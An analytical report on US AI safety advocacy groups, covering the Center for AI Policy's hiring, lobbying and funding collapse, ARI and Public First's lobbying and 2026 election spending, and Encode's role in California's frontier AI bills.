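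By late 2024 the Center had two lobbyists who had worked for members of Congress. Kate Forscey had advised Anna Eshoo, a Democratic representative from Silicon Valley, and Brian Waldrip had been legislative director for John Mica, a Florida Republican. Mark Reddish, who ran external affairs, came from a trade association for emergency services.

The team reached its full size of ten in January 2025. In May, Green-Lowe described 12 people, including one who had just left and one from an outside firm. Eight of them had worked for about ten years or more, which was nearly the reverse of mixed staffing. The Center did combine different skills, and tried to teach AI safety people how to lobby and Washington people why AI might be dangerous. Green-Lowe thought this was going well but said both took time to learn.

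### What it did, and when

The Center's output can be dated only in part.

| Period | Staff | Output |
|---|---|---|
| August to November 2023 | Founders | Draft licensing law, comment to a federal advisory committee |
| April 2024 | First professionals, fewer founders | First full edition of the model law |
| October to December 2024 | Most of the experienced team | Endorsement of two candidates for Congress, joint letter from 12 organisations |
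| January to May 2025 | All ten staff | Plan of smaller measures, demonstrations by 14 universities, second edition of the model law, 15 proposals for defence and spending bills |

The Center held 406 meetings with congressional staff in two years, the vast majority of them in the second year. The increase may partly reflect the hiring of professionals, but the Center's own staff had also roughly doubled by then. Green-Lowe says the meetings lasted 30 minutes, which adds up to roughly 200 hours. He also says the Center met most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate about once a quarter. If every member's office has one such person, that would take over 1,000 meetings a year, so he must have meant a much smaller group.

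Three offices accepted the Center's edits to their draft bills. One edit expanded a safety office's powers, one protected safety officials' financial independence, and one gave new powers to an agency that could use them. None of the bills passed, which Green-Lowe blames on an unusually unproductive Congress. That Congress ended in January 2025, so the edits came before the team was complete. The Center's late-2024 funding appeal, *Support CAIP's advocacy work in 2025*, already mentions accepted edits.

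The edits are hard to credit to one kind of employee. The veterans may have gotten the Center access to the offices, but it was still Green-Lowe who reviewed other people's bills. He has not named the offices because doing so would break Washington's rules of discretion, so a donor cannot easily check how much the changes mattered.

The model law came mostly from the Center's legal and technical team. It would require private audits of the most advanced AI, and a small government office could block a release if an audit was inadequate. It also covered liability, large data centres and emergency powers. The April 2025 edition relied more on private auditors and less on officials, to appeal to Republicans. In January, the Center had also proposed smaller measures on whistleblowers, cybersecurity and safety planning.

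The 2024 election is a simpler explanation for the Center's move towards more modest proposals than mission drift under the influence of Washington professionals. The Center also kept promoting its larger law alongside these proposals.

Other results are harder to trace to the Center:

- It endorsed about a dozen bills, and three sponsors quoted it in their press releases. It was the only listed supporter of a bill to help laboratories check who was ordering synthetic DNA.
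- The Center for AI Policy announced its support for two congressional candidates on 30 October 2024. One of them, Tom Kean Jr., later questioned AI companies about their security promises in language similar to the Center's candidate survey.
- Center for AI Policy's *Coalition Urges Congress to Pass Responsible AI Legislation Before Year End* describes a letter from 12 organisations backing bills that had already cleared committee.
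- Representative Bill Foster and many congressional staff attended the university demonstrations, according to Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition*.

A former research fellow at the Center, who still thinks the work was valuable, admitted after the closure that the staff don't really know what effect they had. The fellow saw the Center as a way to build relationships that would be useful later, at a critical moment. Staff also believed they had helped make press coverage of AI safety groups less hostile. A reviewer of the fellow's account suggested instead that journalists had turned their attention to the AI industry after realising it had more power in Washington.

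### Why the money ran out

In 2024 several donors wrote the Center for AI Policy six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call, but in 2025 its income fell by more than half. Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures and the Long-Term Future Fund, all important funders of AI safety work, turned the Center down. By May it had about $150,000 left and was spending $133,000 a month. It stopped most of its work in June and laid off most of its staff.

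Green-Lowe insists that this was not a planning failure, because the team's size had looked conservative given the money available in 2024. But the Center wrote in its own appeal late that year that it had only enough money secured to get through the first quarter of 2025, and it still expanded the team to ten in January. The Long-Term Future Fund had already rejected it once, in March 2024. A sudden loss of donors is hard to predict, but the Center had almost no protection against one.

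Several people told the former fellow that the Center's worst mistake was hiring too quickly. Some employees did not fit their roles, and the team lacked some skills, including technical expertise. A reorganisation helped, but left some people in jobs that did not suit their backgrounds. The staff also disagreed about how to pursue the Center's aims, and two founders left early. The fellow thought a funder could reasonably count that against the Center.

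The Center might have done better to settle its direction before filling so many posts. Hiring fast may not have been the main problem. An organisation that expects to have little time to influence policy has good reason to hire quickly, and vacancies had hurt the Center's credibility when congressional offices asked whom it represented. Donors were most generous when the team was small and largely new to politics, so experience did not bring in money. At CSET, Jason Matheny's reputation had attracted the money before he hired anyone.

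The case against the funders is that they expect too much of advocacy groups. The former fellow described a standard that only star leaders and staff with substantial experience of AI safety or Congress could meet. But funders have reasons to be cautious. A clumsy campaign can make AI a partisan issue or help pass a bad law that Congress keeps for decades. US donors also cannot deduct donations to a group that lobbies as much as the Center did, and many foundations cannot make such donations.

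Open Philanthropy's rejection supports both explanations. The funder told Green-Lowe that it set an especially high bar for groups like the Center because money for them was scarce. It also praised the Center's policy ideas, but doubted its political ability and thought its lobbying record was too weak. This was in early 2025, so even after the Center had hired experienced lobbyists, Open Philanthropy still thought it was better at policy, the work its founders had started with, than at lobbying.

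Open Philanthropy did fund Americans for Responsible Innovation, a larger advocacy group led by a former congressman, so it had not ruled out advocacy. The former fellow initially blamed funders' attitudes but later gave more weight to the Center's own mistakes. The later view seems right for Open Philanthropy, but most of the other funders gave too little explanation for anyone to tell.

One manager at the Long-Term Future Fund had worked at the Center until February 2024. Green-Lowe repeatedly asked this person for feedback but heard only a general view that political advocacy was unpromising and that the Center was not producing the right results. In a small field, an early employee who leaves disappointed may later advise the people who decide on funding.

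A reader of Green-Lowe's appeal suspected that donors with stakes in AI companies avoid groups that might slow those companies down, but was not confident that this had hurt the Center for AI Policy. The Center's seed funding is evidence against the suspicion, since it came through an organisation sponsored by Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. Some smaller donors judged the Center more favourably than institutional funders did. In *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, Michael Dickens (2024) put it among his top five candidates. He liked its open focus on extinction and its concrete plan, but he had a limited budget and gave his money elsewhere.

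### Research or advocacy

Green-Lowe concluded from the rejections that AI safety donors fund too much research and too little advocacy. In spring 2025, he used organisations' websites and staff profiles to count 202.5 full-time-equivalent researchers and 55.75 full-time-equivalent advocates in US AI governance, or about 3.6 researchers per advocate. He left out his own ten staff because he expected them to lose their jobs. Counting all ten as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1.

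He compared this to building houses. A crew of 1,000 can use a full-time surveyor, but in a crew of two, neither person can spend all their time surveying. Likewise, AI policy research has an effect only if someone turns it into legal text, someone else takes that text to Congress, and politicians vote for it. He argued that with fewer than 60 advocates, most new ideas would go unused.

Many offices also lacked basic knowledge that new research could not provide. At least five were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers, and the director of one district office asked for material explaining what a data centre is. This supports hiring more advocates, but not necessarily senior ones, because a well-trained newcomer can explain these basics if somebody arranges the meeting.

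Green-Lowe's division between researchers and advocates is less clear in practice than in his count. Some RAND researchers, for example, supplied draft text for President Biden's order on AI. His building analogy also assumes that each extra advocate adds about as much as the last. But he estimates a typical congressional aide has only 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI, so a single meeting could use all of it. Advocates reply that a good meeting makes the aide want to spend more time on AI.

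The former fellow was 90% confident that direct advocacy receives between 1 and 15% of spending on AI safety. Someone familiar with the field's funding gave a best guess of 2.5%, which the fellow calculated to be about $20 million a year. The fellow also found more than ten fellowships that lead to research and none that lead directly to advocacy. Most advocates for AI safety have over ten years' experience. Advocacy therefore already relies on senior hires and has no obvious way to replace them.

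### Who judges advocacy groups

Green-Lowe's explanation for the imbalance is that researchers decide where the money goes. He checked the public profiles of staff who evaluate AI safety grants at five funders: the four that had rejected him and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had supported the Center. He sorted them by experience:

- One person was clearly an expert in political advocacy, with several years of full-time work in politics or government that included persuading others to adopt a position. That person counted as 1.
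- Five were close calls, typically with two to four years of such work. Each counted as half an advocacy expert and half a researcher. Some of these were jobs that Longview had advertised but not yet filled.
- Ten had minor experience, equivalent to about a year of internships or side projects, and each counted as 0.15 of an advocacy expert. Three of them also counted as half a researcher.
- Fifteen had mainly done academic-style research, and each counted as one researcher. This group included a few recent graduates.

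The advocacy total is 1 + 2.5 + 1.5 = 5 and the research total is 15 + 2.5 + 1.5 = 19, which gives 3.8 researchers for each advocacy expert. The weights are his judgments, and different weights would change the ratio considerably.

| How to count people | Advocacy experts | Researchers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-Lowe's weights | 5 | 19 | 3.8 |
| Clear cases only | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| Close calls as full advocacy experts | 7.5 | 16.5 | 2.2 |
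| Same, with minor experience worth half | 11 | 16.5 | 1.5 |
| Anyone with political experience as a full expert | 16 | 15 | 0.9 |

Researchers outnumber advocacy experts unless a year of internships counts the same as a career in politics. Green-Lowe's general point therefore holds, but "almost four to one" is much more precise than his method allows. The count of only one clear expert across five funders is more telling because it doesn't depend on the weights.

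The count also cannot show that researchers' preferences caused the rejections, because funders that had already decided to support research would naturally hire people who understand it. It does not show who had the final say on a grant, and it omits the Survival and Flourishing Fund's anonymous advisers.

Green-Lowe concluded from private conversations that many of the outsiders funders consult about politics had only recently moved to Washington, such as first-time congressional fellows. He warned that junior staff may not hear what powerful people say candidly, and may have worked under only one balance of power between the parties. For example, someone who has seen only divided government may badly misjudge what happens when one party controls everything. He also feared that grantmakers would trust these advisers because they were friends.

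He gave no figures for how often this happens. A fellow could still usefully report whether a lobbyist was well prepared and whether colleagues took the visit seriously, but one office's reaction is weak evidence about an organisation that lobbies all of Congress. One governance grantmaker recommends hiring mostly committed young people. A funder staffed this way would have particular reason to seek a veteran's advice as well.

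Green-Lowe sent the five funders a draft of his criticism a week before publishing it. Several funders corrected factual errors, but he thought none had answered his main complaint. One grant manager told him that airing it in public could make politically experienced people harder to recruit. He had also asked for written criteria with scores, but a grantmaker replied that groups would chase any published target, for example by arranging hundreds of pointless meetings with minor staff. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund said its evaluators deliberately use different principles.

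Some funders started to recruit people with more policy experience. Open Philanthropy hired a governance expert in April 2025, shortly after deciding not to fund the Center, and Longview advertised for an AI policy specialist in June.

### The cost of veterans without secure funding

The Center was spending $1.6 million a year and had two lobbyists, which works out to $800,000 per lobbyist. Most of that paid for the staff who supported them. Green-Lowe argued that lobbyists could not do the job without policy and technical experts, organisers, a communications director and someone to run the office. Pay and health insurance came to roughly $150,000 a person, well below what the AI Policy Network offers its senior lobbyist. When the Center offered even less in 2024, the applicants had "serious and obvious problems".

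A senior hire produces little if the employer closes soon after they join. In the worked example, a senior hire contributes nothing for the first six months. On that assumption, someone who joined the Center in January 2025 would have contributed nothing by the time it stopped work in June, while someone who joined a year earlier would have produced 2.75 units. CSET started with five years of funding, so its veterans had time to start contributing.

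A smaller Center might have lasted longer. Green-Lowe rejected cuts because two lobbyists already had to cover 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees. But the Center had five or fewer full-time employees for most of its first year, and it published the first full edition of its model law during that time. Keeping Green-Lowe, one lobbyist and two or three others would have cost about half as much. An outside lobbyist on a short contract would have been even easier to let go when donations fell.

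The veterans took some of their contacts with them to other jobs, and other AI safety groups may still benefit if the veterans stay in the field. The Center lost most of what it had paid for. It kept a small reserve to review important bills confidentially and support its student network. Restarting would take about $150,000 a month for at least six months, or $900,000. By December 2026, Congress was considering three bills that included independent checks, developer liability or emergency powers, much like the Center's model law. The team the Center had built to lobby for such measures had been gone for 18 months.

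## Americans for Responsible Innovation and Public First: former members of Congress in charge

Open Philanthropy rejected the Center for AI Policy but funded Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a larger advocacy group with more senior leaders. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, founded ARI in late 2023 with Eric Gastfriend, who had run a health technology start-up. About two years later, Carson and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, launched Public First, which raises money for elections and advertising.

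Open Philanthropy's *Americans for Responsible Innovation General Support* records a grant of $3 million over two years, about what the Center for AI Policy would have spent in that time. Carson later had far more money with Public First, so it is hard to tell how much the groups achieved through their leaders' seniority and how much through spending.

### Directors and analysts

Carson also served as under secretary of the Army and acting under secretary of defense. He left the House in January 2005, so most of his former colleagues had left by the time ARI launched. He probably brought reputation and judgment more than current contacts. Stewart resigned from the House more recently, in September 2023.

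ARI hired staff with more recent contacts. According to ARI's *Team* page, Doug Calidas, who leads its lobbying, was chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Mitch Kominsky, a vice president, was counsel to Senator John Barrasso, a Republican. ARI can therefore keep some access whichever party controls the Senate.

The page lists 36 people, including one non-resident fellow. Sixteen are founders, vice presidents or directors, and seven are analysts. Even if some titles overstate seniority, ARI does not pair a few senior people with many new entrants.

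The analysts came from places such as fellowships, consulting firms and a House committee, and they publish under their own names. In August 2026, Jessica Maksimov, a former fellow at the Energy Department, wrote a paper on AI as critical infrastructure, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Policy Advocacy in the Public Interest*. Senior people do most of the lobbying, and four of the five government affairs staff are directors or above.

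### What ARI bought with its lobbying budget

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) reported spending $230,000 on lobbying between July and September 2024. Its two lobbyists were Calidas and Satya Thallam, who had been a White House budget official and a Senate committee economist. ARI's lobbying spending since April 2024 had reached $2.81 million by early 2026, according to Legis1, a service that tracks Congress. ARI had paid three outside firms $980,000.

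Some of these contacts overlapped. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Americans for Responsible Innovation* lists an outside lobbyist who had been Senator Joe Manchin's chief of staff, and Calidas had been Manchin's chief counsel. Both men lost Manchin as a contact in office when he left the Senate in January 2025, though Calidas still had Klobuchar.

In January 2026 ARI added a fourth firm, whose two lobbyists had not lobbied the federal government before. Legis1 interprets this as a bet on technical expertise over access. That interpretation seems too strong, since ARI already had several former officials working for it and may just have wanted the fourth firm to offer something different.

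ARI still spends relatively little on influence. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 alone, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026), and ARI's annual spending is about 1% of that. ARI also competes with many more people for officials' attention than it would have a few years ago. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counts 3,570 federal lobbyists working on AI in 2025, up from 1,311 in 2020.

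The senior staff gained access quickly. Eleven weeks after ARI's launch, two senators and three House members from both parties joined Carson at a forum on Capitol Hill (Gastfriend, 2024, *Bipartisan Lawmakers Discuss AI Policy at Americans for Responsible Innovation Forum*). That July, ARI helped present a letter from 50 groups asking the Senate Commerce Committee to give the AI Safety Institute a basis in law (Federation of American Scientists, 2024), but Congress did not pass the authorisation that year. Public First and its election money did not yet exist, so seniority explains more of what ARI achieved in this period than it does later.

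ARI also lobbied on the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Klobuchar was one of the bill's two main sponsors, and it became law in May 2025. The bill had almost no opponents in Congress and would probably have passed anyway, so its passage is weak evidence that hiring her former chief of staff helped ARI. The law also has little to do with catastrophic risk.

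### Public First's money

Public First consists of a nonprofit called Public First Action and three super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. One supports Republicans, one Democrats, and one both. The nonprofit does not have to name its donors, but it cannot make elections its main activity.

In February 2026 Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million but barred the group from using it to influence federal elections. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) described the gift as money to back candidates, as did many other outlets. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections — despite what everyone thought* revealed the restriction in April.

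Transformer argued that the mistake had probably helped Public First. Politicians thought a rich company backed it and may have felt safer supporting regulation, even though Public First could not spend the company's money on their campaigns.

Other donors followed, and Public First Action passed $80 million in June, including $20 million raised in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. In July, Anthropic (2026) announced a second gift of $20 million under the same restriction, bringing the total to more than $100 million. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million to a super PAC (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*).

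The reputation of CSET's founder attracted a large grant. Having two former congressmen in charge may have reassured Public First's donors too, but its organisers credited the surge in donations in June to anger at the other side's spending.

That other side is Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and a national AI law that overrides state laws. Its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. By spring, it and its affiliates had raised over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*.

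### The 2026 elections

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written a state law on AI safety and who came second in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, and Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million opposing him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

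Public First lost its most expensive race despite spending nearly twice as much as its opponent. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not gain much either. The $15 million would have paid a senior lobbyist for 50 years at the middle of the AI Policy Network's salary range. Money given for elections is not always available for salaries, but a donor who cares about both should at least compare the two uses.

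*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Sledge's sources thought the industry had realised how unpopular it was. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI.

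Leading the Future spent $4.8 million, its largest amount on any competitive race, supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost to a Democrat in November. Most Republicans backed by either network also lost, and Democrats won control of Congress.

A super PAC can have a high win rate without changing any result, by backing favourites. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. The same caution applies to groups that favour regulation. Tomorrow Together, a committee unconnected to the industry's networks, won all six of its races, but this is little evidence of its influence unless its candidates might otherwise have lost.

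Several donors can also claim the same victory. Public First's Republican arm spent about $250,000 supporting Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska before his primary. He won in November after the cryptocurrency industry spent almost $13.5 million against his opponent.

Public opinion probably mattered more than either network. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counts 136 races for federal office or state governor in which advertisements attacked technology companies or promised to hold them to account. The group campaigns against those companies, so it has a reason to stress their unpopularity. But *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also credits voters' anger about data centres with helping Democrats.

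Even that influence is uncertain. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) cites a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote for Congress, but more voters said this about corruption and the cost of living. Nobody has shown that Carson's or Stewart's experience changed the result of a race.

### The fight over state laws

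The longest fight has been over whether the federal government should stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on such laws from a budget bill, and in December Congress left a similar measure out of the annual defence bill.

The dates help separate the effect of senior staff from that of election spending. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and Public First some months later, so neither could have influenced the July vote. ARI had lobbied on the budget bill, and its senior staff may have helped. But state governors, attorneys general and child-safety groups had also opposed the ban. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who withdrew her support for a compromise just before the vote, led the effort to remove the ban. Public First later backed her campaign for governor of Tennessee.

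When Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte circulated their three-year override in June 2026, ARI helped organise a letter from over 200 state lawmakers opposing it. ARI also publicised a petition campaign aimed at Trahan in her home state of Massachusetts. As of December, Trahan's own FRONTIER Act would leave stronger state laws in force.

This is the best evidence of ARI's influence, because ARI campaigned against Trahan's proposal and Trahan's next bill dropped the part it opposed. But Trahan was also facing a backlash against AI companies in an election year. ARI's visible pressure came from state lawmakers and voters, not from a former chief of staff calling an old colleague, and some of that work needs organisers more than veterans.

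In September 2026, ARI announced a state advocacy programme with a dozen new staff to cover all 50 states (Rocco, *Americans for Responsible Innovation Launches State-Level AI Advocacy Initiative*).

### Veterans on both sides

Leading the Future also hired experienced political operators. Zac Moffatt, one of its two leaders, co-founded the Republican consulting firm Targeted Victory. The other, Josh Vlasto, worked for the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo and is a spokesman for Fairshake. Nathan Leamer, who runs an affiliated nonprofit, was a vice president at Targeted Victory, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*.

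These advantages may partly cancel out, as in the lobbying fights Leech and colleagues studied, because each side can get a meeting with the same senator and pay for advertisements that answer the other's.

Leaving the other side unopposed could still do harm. Jacob Eliosoff, an investor and donor, told Curi that he started giving because he feared a repeat of 2024, when cryptocurrency money influenced the positions of most candidates. If a legislator supports an AI bill because Public First might defend them, the group's money has had an effect even if it spends nothing on that race. Such effects are real but nearly impossible to count, and a group that has achieved nothing can also claim them.

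### What happens when professionals take over a movement

ARI and Public First are good cases to check for mission drift, because most of their senior people came from politics, the military or business. Sociologists have studied similar changes in other movements since the 1970s.

In *The Trend of Social Movements in America* (1973), John McCarthy and Mayer Zald argued that paid professionals were taking over work that volunteers once did. Foundations and wealthy supporters funded this work, and members often did little more than send money. Many of these supporters would not benefit directly if the movement succeeded. Leaders who depend on such donors have good reason to pay attention to their wishes.

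ARI's funding could slow any drift away from severe risks. Its grant from Open Philanthropy came from the funder's programme on risks from advanced AI, so ARI would please that donor by keeping severe risks on its agenda. Public First also has to persuade voters, who may respond more to jobs or children's safety.

Suzanne Staggenborg tested some of these ideas in *The Consequences of Professionalization and Formalization in the Pro-Choice Movement* (1988), a study of national and local abortion-rights groups in the United States. She found that volunteers and other non-professionals started the movement and introduced most of its new tactics. Professional managers then brought in formal procedures and a clearer division of work. These changes helped groups survive when public interest fell, and paid staff had time to maintain coalitions.

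The professionalised groups also relied more on lobbying and less on disruptive protest. Yet they kept their main aim of legal abortion, and some used their greater resources to organise local supporters. They moved to lobbying partly because the Supreme Court had legalised abortion nationally in 1973 and opponents had turned to Congress.

So a change in tactics does not show that professionals have changed an organisation's goals. But outsiders could easily check whether abortion-rights groups were still pursuing their goal. They would find it much harder to tell whether ARI has abandoned "responsible innovation", because that phrase covers almost any AI policy.

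### Has ARI's agenda changed?

Senior people founded ARI, so there is no earlier period under newcomers to compare it with. The best baseline is ARI's launch statement, *Announcing Americans for Responsible Innovation* (Carson and Gastfriend, 2024).

| Area | March 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Present harms | Algorithmic bias, interference in elections | Children's safety, companion chatbots, scams, privacy |
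| National security | Export controls, competitiveness | America's lead, AI-enabled cyber, chemical and biological threats |
| Emerging risks | Unpredictable threats from more capable AI | Misuse and misalignment of powerful systems |

The agenda was broad from the start. Of its three areas, the one covering the least catastrophic risks has changed most, moving from bias to children and scams, which are easier to raise with Republicans. The other two now cover severe risks more explicitly, including misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend.

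The published priorities of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) may not match its daily work, so the next table shows what ARI chose to speak about. It sorts 20 items from spring to September 2026 by main subject. Nine are news stories from ARI's *In the News* and 11 are press releases.

| Main subject | Items |
|---|---|
| Severe risks, including model testing, AI incidents, whistleblowers and talks with China | 11 |
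| Chip exports and smuggling | 2 |
| Federal override of state laws | 2 |
| Data centres | 2 |
| Mixed or other | 3 |

None was mainly about jobs or children, though the new state programme will cover both. The count is small and depends on how the items are classified. If whistleblower protection and relations with China were not counted as severe risks, that category would have seven items, or about a third. AI agents also broke into several companies' systems that summer, so any group working on AI policy would have talked more about dangerous models. Still, an organisation that had lost interest in catastrophic risk would be unlikely to publish this mix of items.

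The most detailed proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), is also evidence against drift. It would have the government examine developers of the most advanced models and assign some of their auditors. Developers would also report every quarter on how far AI was automating their own research. Few voters ask for these reports, which would do little for children or workers. They mainly serve people who worry that AI could soon improve itself faster than anyone can control it.

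### A coalition or a diluted cause

Public First gives more reason for doubt. Its website describes its purpose as "mitigating major AI risks", according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026). But when Public First announced its $80 million, Stewart talked about protecting children, defending American workers and keeping technology from China.

This can be read as ordinary coalition building. A senator who cares about chatbots that harm teenagers may vote against federal override, and that vote also protects state laws on catastrophic risk. ARI's campaign against override worked this way. Tech Policy Press' *A New Section 230*, which ARI promotes, compares override to the legal shield that has protected social media companies. Someone can accept that comparison without believing AI might cause human extinction.

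The other reading is that the coalition will eventually determine which cause the groups pursue. A legislator who won with Public First's help may think that backing a law on children's chatbots is enough to return the favor. Staff who spend most of the week on such laws may come to judge their success by how many pass.

The two readings imply different behaviour in a negotiation. Suppose party leaders offer strong protections for children in return for overriding state laws on the most advanced models. A group using popular issues to reduce catastrophic risk should refuse, while a group whose aims have drifted would be tempted to accept. ARI has made it easier to judge which description fits by publishing its minimum conditions for a federal law in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*.

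There is less evidence about the commitment of individual senior staff. ARI's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* lists Carson and Gastfriend among the organization's donors, and giving money to one's own employer is a better sign of commitment than using the right vocabulary. Few of the other senior staff list earlier jobs in AI safety. Their published work has kept to the agenda, but the founders and donors set that agenda, and outsiders can't see what a lobbyist is willing to concede in a senator's office.

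Carson's two roles also create a conflict. ARI takes no money from companies, to stay independent, but Public First Action has taken $40 million from Anthropic, which ARI wants the government to regulate. ARI still called for strict federal oversight of all leading developers after Anthropic's first gift, and its blueprint lists Anthropic's security incidents among the reasons. But a legislator who hears from Carson about AI safety may reasonably ask which organisation he is speaking for.

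## Encode and ControlAI: young advocates and frontier AI laws

The best evidence against paying for seniority comes from two advocacy groups that got quick results with people new to politics. Sneha Revanur was 15 when she founded Encode in 2020, and five years later it co-sponsored California's law on frontier AI. ControlAI began asking British lawmakers for meetings in late 2024 without knowing any of them, and 125 had signed its statement on superintelligence by May 2026. Both groups had help from far more experienced people, most of whom were not on the payroll.

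### How Encode changed

Revanur started Encode to campaign against harms that AI was already causing, especially in criminal justice. She told 80,000 Hours that friends had tried to convince her of the dangers of more powerful AI, but she took them seriously only after ChatGPT came out in her first year at college. Encode's aims shifted towards catastrophic risk.

At first Encode relied on unpaid high-school and college students. They could get a lot of people to phone a member of Congress, but the calls seldom produced the results Encode wanted, and Revanur gave up on the model. By mid-2026 Encode had a paid team of ten, including two lawyers and a director of California policy in Sacramento. One of its two executive directors came from technical jobs at NASA and Deloitte, and the other had studied data science, political science and Russian. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel, had worked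 for the Senate Judiciary Committee and then for another group on California's first bill, according to Encode's *Nathan Calvin*.

So even Encode stopped relying on its youngest recruits. Its progress is less surprising than its founder's age makes it seem, because Revanur had five years' practice by the time California's law passed. After five years, a new entrant in the worked example would produce 1.1 units a year, just over half of full output.

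### The two California bills

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both bills. California lets outside organisations co-sponsor a bill and join the negotiations over its text, and Encode did so for both. For the first, SB 1047, Encode recruited labour unions and Hollywood actors and coordinated letters of support. Both houses passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the most expensive models, regardless of how they were used.

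Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. They included the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and Tino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court. Their report recommended transparency and whistleblower protections, and Wiener based the second bill, SB 53, on it.

The first version of SB 53 included protections for whistleblowers and plans for a public computing cluster, according to an analysis by the California State Senate. The Senate passed the bill 37 to 0 in May 2025, before Wiener added requirements to publish safety plans and report incidents. The Assembly passed the expanded bill 45 to 7 in September, according to the California Legislature, and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

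The table compares the two bills with New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main companies covered | Those spending over $100 million to train a model | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
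| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | Usually 15 days | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine | A share of the model's computing cost | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

SB 1047 would have let the state stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, while SB 53 mainly makes companies disclose what they are doing about the danger. Revanur concedes that many companies already published safety plans voluntarily. She thinks the larger gain is that states are building offices that can regulate AI and could act quickly if Congress does not.

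### What Encode won and lost

A September 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly lists further concessions that Wiener made in the last weeks: the maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million, contractors lost their whistleblower protection, and companies with less than $500 million in revenue got lighter duties. Encode told CalMatters that the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments (*Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*).

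Revanur is proudest that the law covers models that companies use only internally. Industry lobbyists wanted this removed, and she says it survived primarily because Encode negotiated hard. The lobbyists did win a concession, in that developers no longer have to publish their risk assessments for internal models and instead send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Employees can still raise the alarm about these models.

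This is a good example of knowledge of AI mattering more than knowledge of government. However, the account of who saved the provision comes from Encode's founder, and the bill had two other co-sponsors, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action.

SB 53 was also an easier bill to pass. New models had made legislators more anxious about AI, and Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse it, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. Revanur accepts this but argues that the failed bill helped SB 53 pass by building the coalition and leading Newsom to convene his experts. She is probably right, but the second attempt took another year, which is a long time for anyone who expects their chance to influence AI to end in 18 months.

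The campaign also showed why a small group needs a lawyer. In late summer 2025, as the bill neared its final votes, a sheriff's deputy served Calvin at home with a subpoena from OpenAI. Encode had filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI called the subpoena routine, but Encode's staff worried that their conversations with legislators might become public. Relations later improved, and OpenAI backed a stronger bill in Illinois.

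### New York's RAISE Act

Encode had fewer formal ways to take part in New York, where groups usually cannot join the negotiations as they can in California. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025. Bores had a master's degree in computer science and had worked at the software company Palantir, so he needed less technical help than most legislators.

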